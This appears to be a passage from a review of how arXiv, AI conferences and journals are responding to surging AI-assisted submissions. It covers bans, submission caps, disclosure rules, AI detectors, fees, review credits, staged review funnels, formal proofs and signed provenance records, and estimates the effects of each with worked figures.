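arXiv announced its harshest penalty in May 2026. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output. Invented references count, and so do leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, authors would have to get papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them.

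The terms are somewhat softer in practice. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year. Only some have to submit peer-reviewed work, and that restriction typically ends after three such papers.

Reese Richardson, who studies paper mills, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, authors have little reason to fear punishment. Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 3,353 invented references on arXiv in August 2025. If each affected paper contained two, arXiv would have had about 1,700 papers to handle that month. At an hour per paper, including appeals, that would be full-time work for about ten people.

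Even a few bans could deter authors if they expect a severe penalty for being caught. Anna Abalkina, another specialist in research fraud, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. But mills may be the least affected, because they can check references with software and submit under another customer's name.

The ban may fall on people who did not use AI carelessly. An author can copy an invented reference from Google Scholar in good faith. arXiv also normally holds all co-authors responsible, including those who never looked at the reference list. Sigurðsson says this responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be listed as authors. If someone posts a paper in the name of a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

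The number of suspensions doesn't appear to be public. Even strict enforcement would leave most of the workload in place, because a pointless paper with correct references breaks none of these rules.

### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month. It had already limited them to three active submissions at once since 2024 (闻乐, 2026). Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators could deal individually with the few people who exceeded it. arXiv calls the monthly cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

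Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap applies to everyone, although arXiv blames a small share of authors for much of the strain. The cap can delay a student posting thesis chapters or a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, so one moderator's doubtful decision can use up half an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi also notes that arXiv hasn't said what would lead it to lift the cap.

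The cap is also easy to avoid, because arXiv counts each paper only against the person who submits it. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. A paper mill could spread its submissions across its customers' accounts in the same way.

The cap didn't reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education reported 42,152 submissions in October, compared with 40,363 in September. October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years, but monthly counts vary too much for one small difference to show that the cap slowed them.

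The cap was never likely to have a large effect. In September, 53 people were named on more than five mathematics papers. If each had personally submitted six, the cap would have stopped 212 of the field's 8,203 papers, or 2.6%. It would also have stopped some papers from authors with three to five, but a limit per person can do little about growth that comes mainly from more people writing papers.

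### Caps and compulsory reviewing at ICLR

For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions. It also limited each author to one paper that had no author qualified to review. To qualify, an author must have published at one of the main AI conferences or journals on ICLR's list. According to ICLR's author guidelines, the organisers will reject excess papers at random.

The 20-paper limit affects very few people. ICLR's chairs report that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. They found it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but feared a lower limit would harm junior researchers who can't control how many papers their supervisor joins.

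The newcomer limit covers more papers. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those, or 8% of all submissions, had an author with more than one such paper. If each of these authors had written two, the limit would have removed half of those papers, or 4% of all submissions. The chairs expected much higher numbers in 2027.

Newcomers' papers that reached reviewers were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the reviewing committee, but the chairs say many of the newcomers' papers were excellent. The limit can therefore exclude good work, especially by researchers who have published in another discipline or who have several rejected papers to resubmit. It also gives them a reason to list a qualified colleague as a co-author who did none of the work. The chairs say they are watching for this.

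ICLR received more than twice as many papers in 2027 as in 2026 despite both limits. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that the earlier trend would have produced about 26,400 papers, 14,000 fewer than ICLR reviewed. The limits didn't stop the surge, but it might have been larger without them.

Compulsory reviewing, unlike a cap, adds to the supply of reviewers. Anyone on three or more ICLR 2027 papers had to review at least six papers, and every submission with a qualified author needed at least one such author registered to review at least three. The individual minimum stays at six however many papers someone submits. Twenty papers need about 60 reviews at three each, but an author on all 20 has to review only six. Their co-authors may have to review too, but papers written only by newcomers are exempt and bring in no reviewers.

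Conference organisers can make people submit reviews more easily than they can make them read the papers carefully. ICML warned in 2026 that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers desk-rejected. Such threats may encourage busy reviewers to let an LLM write their reviews. ICLR's 2027 reviews show signs of much more AI use, although newer models and heavier workloads could also explain the increase.

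### Names and videos at STOC

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows AI but makes authors show that they understand their work. Its committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work.

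The video should take little effort for someone who understands a proof and much more for someone who doesn't, which is what makes a signal informative in Spence's model. It could become less informative if authors read out an AI-written script, since viewers of a recording can't ask follow-up questions. It also puts people who are uncomfortable speaking English on camera at a disadvantage, and publishing names may lead reviewers to favour famous authors.

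STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous editions. The new rules didn't keep the total down, though they might still have discouraged some people. AI can now prove real theorems, so some of the additional papers may be good. ICLR has long revealed every paper's authors after review, even for rejected papers, and its submissions have soared anyway, which is another reason to doubt that publicity deters many authors.

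### Why disclosure doesn't reduce volume

Journals have mostly asked for disclosure instead of limiting submissions. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, *PNAS*, 2026) examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew rapidly at journals with and without policies, with no significant difference between the two groups.

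A full-text search of 164,000 papers found that only 76 of the roughly 75,000 published since 2023 disclosed AI use, or about 0.1%. Even if only one in ten of those 75,000 papers had used AI, about 99% of the ones that did would not have disclosed it in the text. Some researchers may have told the journal on a submission form that readers never see.

The comparison doesn't prove that policies have no effect. Journals that received more AI-written papers may have adopted policies sooner, which could hide a small reduction. Authors often write a paper before choosing a journal, too. Because He and Bu studied published papers, they couldn't see whether policies changed what authors submitted.

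Disclosure rules are unlikely to reduce volume. Most policies allow authors to use LLMs, and a disclosure takes seconds to write, while the LLM may have saved days of work. The rules may also put honest authors at a disadvantage, because editors might think less of a paper that discloses AI use, and authors who stay silent face little risk since a journal can rarely prove that they used it.

ICLR now requires an AI use statement in every paper, so an author who wants to hide AI use has to make a false statement instead of saying nothing. The rule may produce more honest answers, but reviewers will have just as many papers to read.

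### Detectors as grounds for punishment

A journal that can't rely on disclosure could run submissions through an AI-text detector and reject any that it flags. Whether that would be fair depends mostly on how often the detector flags human writing that an LLM has lightly edited, since many journals permit such editing.

Suppose a conference that allows light editing by LLMs receives 10,000 papers, of which an LLM wrote 1,000, lightly edited 2,000 and had no part in the other 7,000. A detector that catches 97% of the AI-written papers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the human-written ones would flag 970 and 7 respectively. If it flags none of the edited papers, as in the NeurIPS chairs' test of ten samples, fewer than 1% of the flagged papers followed the rules. If it flags 64% of them, the low end of the range in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, that adds 1,280 papers, and 57%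 of the flagged papers followed the rules.

Scores also depend on the settings. In the NeurIPS chairs' check, more than three times as many papers scored at least 90% with the longer text windows as with the shorter ones. Authors can't easily defend themselves against such a score, because there is no particular error to explain.

At its 2026 conference, ICLR used AI detectors only to advise area chairs (ICLR, 2026). It ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told the chairs only about reviews that both labelled entirely AI-generated. The chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. Reviewers lost their place in the pool for repeatedly writing poor reviews, not for a detector score.

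ICLR desk-rejected papers for invented references, which people can verify. Its software made many mistakes, such as flagging real references whose foreign titles the authors had translated, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. This protects honest authors well, but it takes expert time, which the rules are supposed to save. Sigurðsson adds that arXiv's detection tools soon become outdated as AI models improve and authors adapt to the tools.

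### Which rules have outcome data

Only disclosure policies have been tested in a large comparison of venues with and without the rule, and it found no detectable slowing of AI-assisted writing. For arXiv's monthly cap and the limits at ICLR and STOC, submission totals are available from before and after. All three totals rose, so none of these limits reversed the growth, but it's unclear from the totals how many papers each limit prevented.

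The other rules have a rationale, but apparently no one has published a measurement of their effects yet. Most of them could be tested with records that arXiv and the conferences already hold.

| Rule | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Prior review for surveys and position papers (arXiv) | How many of the papers turned away later pass peer review, and how long that takes |
| Endorsement (arXiv) | The number of first-time authors from each country and type of institution before and after January 2026 |
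| One-year ban (arXiv) | The rate of invented references since May 2026, compared with servers that have no such ban |
| Two submissions a month (arXiv) | How many people reach the limit, and whether their co-authors start submitting instead |
| Newcomer limit (ICLR) | How many newcomers' papers gained a qualified author who had never worked with the others |
| Compulsory reviewing (ICLR) | Whether reviewers who had to take part catch as many planted errors as volunteers |
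| Author videos (STOC) | Whether papers with unconvincing videos turn out to contain more errors |

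## Proposals for redesigning how claims are checked

Caps and bans do not change how claims are checked. Other proposals would charge for checking, reorganise it, automate parts of it, or change what authors gain when their work passes. Few have been properly tested, and most of the evidence comes from models and small pilots.

### Submission fees

Every submission costs a journal money, even one it rejects. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript submissions are up* (2025) points out that journals pay per paper for their submission systems, and that staff have to check each paper before an editor sees it. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals open to unsolicited papers charge authors to submit. Among the top fifty, 68% charged a fee, compared with 2% of the bottom fifty. The median fee was $143.

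A fee also discourages long shots. Leaving out the cost of waiting for a decision, Fourie's model implies that an author should submit if:

p × (V − C) ≥ f

Here p is the chance of acceptance, V is the value of publishing in this journal, C is the value of going straight to the next one, and f is the fee. Suppose V − C is $2,000 and the fee is $100. An author with a 30% chance expects to gain $600 before the fee and so submits, while an author with a 3% chance expects to gain $60 and doesn't. The break-even chance is 5%.

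Suppose the author with the 30% chance has no grant and a small salary, so that losing $100 hurts as much as losing $800 would hurt a well-funded colleague. That author needs a 40% chance to break even and so doesn't submit a promising paper, while the colleague submits one with a 6% chance.

Waivers can help people who can't afford submission fees. *Management Science* charges $79 but waives the fee for anyone who says they can't afford it, according to its *Submission Fee Waivers*. But people submitting junk can also claim a waiver that is honour-based.

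Fees also rely on authors knowing their chances of acceptance. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a computer-science conference where the median author predicted a 70% chance, while the true rate was about 25%. An author who mistakes a 3% chance for 10% will still pay the $100. A quota only requires authors to rank their own papers, which they seem to do well. At ICML, authors' rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

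Lawford's model also shows how a fee can exclude some authors. Suppose each author has eight papers, the journal can review an average of two per author, and any fee deters half the authors twice as strongly as the rest. To cut submissions to what it can review, the journal must raise the fee until the more sensitive half submit nothing and the others submit four papers each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reviewed papers then have an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota where everyone submits their best two. If the fee deterred all authors equally, the average would be 0.88, higher than under the quota, because authors with more good papers could submit more.

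Nobody knows where papers deterred by a fee go. Fourie calculates that each paper generates an average of 1.94 submissions if half of rejected authors try again after each rejection, up to a limit of five journals, and five submissions if all of them do. A fee reduces the total work of reviewing only if it leads authors to try fewer journals or to choose journals that use fewer reviews. Otherwise, it moves the work to other journals.

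Journals and conferences that have just introduced fees could test this by tracing the papers they lose. *California Management Review* could do so, having begun charging in September 2026 after finding its submission caps insufficient. So could the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026, whose organisers announced a $100 fee for each paper with an author who was also on another submission. In the *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), they promised to spend the proceeds on reviewers and to assess the results.

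### Deposits, review credits and a lottery

A refundable deposit would cost good authors less than a fee. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) lists earlier proposals to refund the fee if the journal accepts the paper. In the $100 example, a refund lowers the break-even chance of acceptance only from 5% to 4.8%, so the deposit would deter almost the same papers.

A journal could instead keep the deposit only when it desk-rejects the paper. At *Organization Science*'s desk-rejection rates, a $100 deposit would cost authors an average of about $70 for a heavily AI-written paper and about $44 for one written with little or no AI. The gap is modest because editors desk-reject many human-written papers too. Fourie also notes that a refund doesn't help an author who lacks the cash for the deposit.

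Journals could ask authors for peer reviews instead of fees. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (Ozer, 2026) describes a journal where researchers earn one credit for each manuscript they review and spend one for each paper they submit. In Ozer's simulation, a community that grew from 40 to about 330 members submitted about 603 papers, and the median wait for a full set of reviewers was seven days.

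Requiring authors to spend a credit earned by reviewing each time they submit a paper would treat rich and poor authors more equally than a submission fee. But it might not restrain submissions for long, because each paper uses up one credit and creates three, one for each review it needs. Reviewers would also earn credits whether or not they read the paper carefully, and an LLM can write a review in minutes.

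Tang and colleagues model a system in which authors can volunteer for a small risk, such as 10%, that their paper is randomly rejected before review. In their model, authors with weak papers would volunteer if they cared enough about the quality of what they read, because reviewers with fewer papers to review would judge the rest better. This benefit depends on the assumption that a slightly lighter load makes reviewers far more accurate, for which there is little evidence.

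### Full reviews only for the leading papers

Arbuzov and colleagues would let everyone submit but stop giving every paper three full reviews. For each 1,000 submissions, their staged funnel would work as follows:

1. An AI checks every paper for clear writing and basic errors of reasoning, and turns back about 200.
2. For each remaining paper, an AI drafts a short summary in a fixed format covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct it.
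3. Each submission supplies one of its authors as a reader. Readers sort summaries from best to worst in sets of ten, and twenty different readers rank each paper.
4. The top 300 papers get three full reviews, which check whether each paper delivers what its summary claims. The conference accepts 245.

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this would take about 87 working years for the papers at ICLR 2027, compared with 188 for the first round of reviews that ICLR actually ran. Their estimate excludes the half hour or so that authors would spend correcting each summary. Including it would add about ten years, but the saving would still be large. In their simulations, ICLR's limit on newcomers saved only about 4% of reviewing hours.

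They also expect the funnel to select better papers. When the simulated conference accepted a quarter of submissions, the funnel found 76% of the papers that belonged in the top quarter, compared with 57% for three full reviews of every paper. The funnel did better because twenty quick judgments cancel out more individual error than three slow ones.

This depends on how well people can judge a paper from its summary, which nobody has measured. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that placing a summary in a set of ten is as reliable as a full review. When they made the placements three times as noisy, the funnel still accepted 86% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the current system.

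That test covers only random errors. If all twenty readers prefer fashionable ideas, or work that is easy to summarise, averaging their rankings won't remove that bias. Readers also compete with the papers they rank. Authors rejected at the summary stage would receive no written review.

The ALMA observatory in Chile already has applicants for telescope time rank each other's proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, the rankings showed the same broad trends as those of expert panels. But papers, unlike these plans for future observations, make claims that someone has to check. A conference could test the funnel by running it alongside ordinary review on the same submissions.

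### Separate scores, and reviews that ignore polish

A single accept-or-reject decision combines two questions, whether a result is sound and whether it matters. *Testing Better Ways for Scientists to Make Science Work Better* argues that combining them favours novelty over rigour and undervalues replications. It describes a pilot of the Discovery Stack, a review process in which reviewers score quality and impact separately. According to Bichler and Gopal, the quality scores were more consistent across reviewers.

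A classification in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) would predict that pattern. A reviewer can see whether a paper reports its methods fully and can find some technical flaws, but cannot yet know how important the result will be. Separate scores would be particularly useful if AI produces many papers that are correct but minor, because readers could tell those papers from important ones.

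The weakness is that many users want a single verdict, so a hiring committee might look only at the impact score, which is the less reliable one. The idea is also not new, as a review of the pilot on PREreview points out. *PLOS ONE* has long accepted papers for soundness regardless of their importance, but editors there still accepted fraudulent work.

Other projects publish more than a score. The Unjournal evaluates papers outside journals and rates them on several dimensions. It completed full evaluations of 45 papers in 2024 and 2025 (Reinstein, 2025, *Exceptional Research from The Unjournal*). The planned journal described in *An alignment journal* would have a reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. Both approaches give outsiders more information than an acceptance alone, but they take experts' time.

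Bichler and Gopal's model implies that journals should commit to ignoring presentation, for example by using review forms that put questions about the contribution first. Reviewers do seem to respond to presentation. In an experiment Bichler and Gopal cite, economists rated working papers higher after language editing. But clearer language may also have helped the economists see what a paper contributed, in which case ignoring presentation would discard useful information.

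A fixed-format summary could remove some of a paper's polish before reviewers read it, whereas telling them to ignore polish may not work. Conferences could test this by randomly giving reviewers either the original paper or a version rewritten in a standard format. Agreement between reviewers would be a poor measure of success. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who all liked polish, the reviewers agreed more often but accepted fewer of the best papers.

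### AI that checks evidence instead of predicting scores

Many AI review tools imitate human reviews or predict human scores. You et al. argue that this produces more verdicts without more checking. They want AI to audit a paper's evidence, for example by comparing its code with its description of the method, and to leave a record that a person can inspect.

One proposal is to score a check by dividing the hours it takes by how decisive it is, on a scale up to 1, with lower scores being better. A ten-hour check that settles a question scores ten, while a four-hour check with a decisiveness of 0.2 scores twenty. A slow test that ends a dispute can therefore score better than a quick one that leaves it open.

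Suppose a journal receives 1,100 papers and can check 200. According to a formula by You and colleagues, it would have to check about 52% of them to keep a correlation of 0.9 between scores and true value, if misleading appearances vary as much as true value does. To check that many, the journal would need AI to reduce the effort per check by about 65%. That is a demanding target, but AI wouldn't have to check everything or judge importance.

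Authors can learn to satisfy an automated check without doing the work it is meant to verify. You et al. cite an LLM assistant that helped NeurIPS authors complete a checklist in 2024. It improved compliance, but authors could fool it with made-up justifications. Journals would therefore need to keep testing their tools with planted errors, especially because AI reviewers vary widely in how many they find.

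Reference checks are the easiest to automate. Because most flagged references are real, a flag should lead to a question for the author, not an automatic rejection. Journals could also ask authors to supply the cited passage that supports each important claim. Software could confirm that the passage is in the source, and a reviewer could judge its relevance without reading the whole work. This would mean more work for honest authors, and an LLM could still pick out a passage that only seems relevant.

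### What a formal proof settles

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), an internal Claude model found the results, and the proof-checking language Lean verified the proofs. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

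As with Bichler and Gopal's proofs, Lean checks only whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Reviewers didn't have to spend months looking for a gap in the reasoning, and it didn't matter that an AI had written it. Someone still has to confirm that the definitions in Lean match the paper's wording, because a proof can be correct but address the wrong problem.

Checking the proof in Lean couldn't establish whether people's encrypted data was safe. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem but not how many steps it takes to break a real key. Suppose, for example, that an attack on a problem of size n takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)² steps. For n = 1,024, that is 2^100, or about 10^30 steps. Halving the exponent gives about 10^15 steps, which is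 far closer to feasible, yet both attacks are quasi-polynomial.

Experts had to make that judgment. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. A proof checker can't produce such forecasts and advice.

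Formal proof could relieve reviewers in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where submissions have grown very quickly. It can't establish that a drug works or that a witness told the truth, because those claims depend on observations.

### Publishing first and reviewing afterwards

The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright (2021) argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* that science should abolish peer review before publication. Authors would post papers when they considered them ready, and other researchers would assess them afterwards. Heesen and Bright examine the likely effects on scientists' behaviour, such as faster sharing of results and less time spent reviewing, and conclude that the effects are positive or neutral wherever the evidence allows a confident judgment.

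AI makes papers easy to produce, which strengthens part of this argument. Review before publication takes up expert time on every paper that passes the editor, while readers who assess papers afterwards can ignore those that nobody needs. But without review before publication, outsiders would lose a mark they rely on to judge papers, and readers with too many papers to choose from may turn to famous names. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom (2022) defends review before publication in *Peer Review May Not Be Such a Bad Idea*. arXiv's recent rules show that even a site that doesn't review papers needs people to keep junk out.

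*Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, a later paper by Marcus Arvan, Bright and Heesen, argues that open review would sort papers better because more people would assess each one. If each reviewer independently makes the right call 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 21 about 83%. But this improvement depends on each paper having many reviewers, and in a flood of submissions most papers may attract no careful readers.

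Reviewers also need to make different mistakes from one another, because copied opinions add no evidence. Journals could protect themselves by choosing reviewers with different training and methods. Using AI models from different companies gives only limited protection, as Wei and colleagues' panel showed.

### Limiting what one reviewer can decide

Wang and colleagues note that many review judgments can't be verified when the decision is made, so they propose having judgments examined rather than trying to make reviewers more accurate. A second person or an AI would check any influential judgment before it affects the decision, asking whether the evidence supports it, whether the reviewer read the paper correctly, and whether the problem is serious enough to matter. Authors could challenge the judgment, and the journal would keep a record of those that turned out to be poorly supported.

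In one proposal, an AI writes a critique and people assess it. Separately, people write critiques and an AI assigns the scores. This might prevent one careless review from getting a good paper rejected. But a second check takes more time, and a checker who shares the reviewer's assumptions may approve a bad judgment.

Wang and colleagues tried this version on one borderline paper with four human supervisors. All four found supervising the AI's critique easier than ordinary reviewing. But only two chose to consult the paper itself, so the task may have been easier partly because they checked less. The test shows that people can carry out the procedure but not that it leads to better decisions.

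### Hiring on a few selected works

Other proposals aim to reduce the reward for writing many papers. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* argues that journals can't solve the problem while universities hire and promote people by counting publications. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from a group of faculty in theoretical computer science. They urge hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

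Under such a rule, a fourth paper adds little to an application unless it is better than one of the other three. An author could still write thirty papers and list the three that did best, which is why the test of understanding matters. Committees would also have to read the work and judge it, and the *Organization Science* editors note that many universities avoid such judgments because they worry about fairness and lawsuits.

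Britain's national research assessments provide some evidence that researchers respond to changes in how they are judged. In a 2008 study of these assessments, Henk Moed found that British scientists published many more articles when the 1992 assessment asked for total publication counts. After the assessors announced a shift from quantity to quality for 1996, scientists gradually published more in highly cited journals. These changes applied nationwide, and a single department changing its own criteria would have much less effect.

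### Signed records of origin

For images and news, some companies want to prove where a file came from instead of trying to detect fakes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for this. A camera or editing program records details such as the device, the time and any edits, adds a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a secret key. If someone later alters the file without signing a new record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

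A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed that record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the picture shows what its caption says. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen that displays an AI-generated image. A flawed camera can also sign an image it didn't take. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could do this.

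A missing signature proves very little, because most genuine recordings have none and a screenshot removes any signature the original had. If people came to treat unsigned files as fake, liars would find it easier to dismiss genuine footage from an ordinary phone. Signatures are most useful to a news agency that wants to show that a photo is its own and unaltered. An editor who receives a signed file from a stranger still has to find out who the stranger is.

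### Which failure each proposal addresses

| Failure | Proposals that address it most directly | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Too much volume | Fees, deposits, hiring on selected works | Whether reviewers judge the remaining papers well |
| Inaccurate checking | AI auditing, reference checks, formal proof, varied reviewers | Whether a correct result matters |
| Uninformative acceptance | Staged funnel, separate scores, hiding polish, second checks on influential judgments | Biases that all reviewers share |
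| Lost trust | Signed records, published reviews | Whether the signed or reviewed claim is true |

Some proposals work better together. The fee that discourages researchers from sending *Management Science* papers unlikely to be accepted also helps pay for its checks on authors' data and code, according to the journal's *Submission Fee FAQ*. *Fighting Fire with Fire* reports that the journal received 4,710 submissions a year before its recent growth. At $79 each, that many would raise about $370,000 a year if nobody claimed a waiver.
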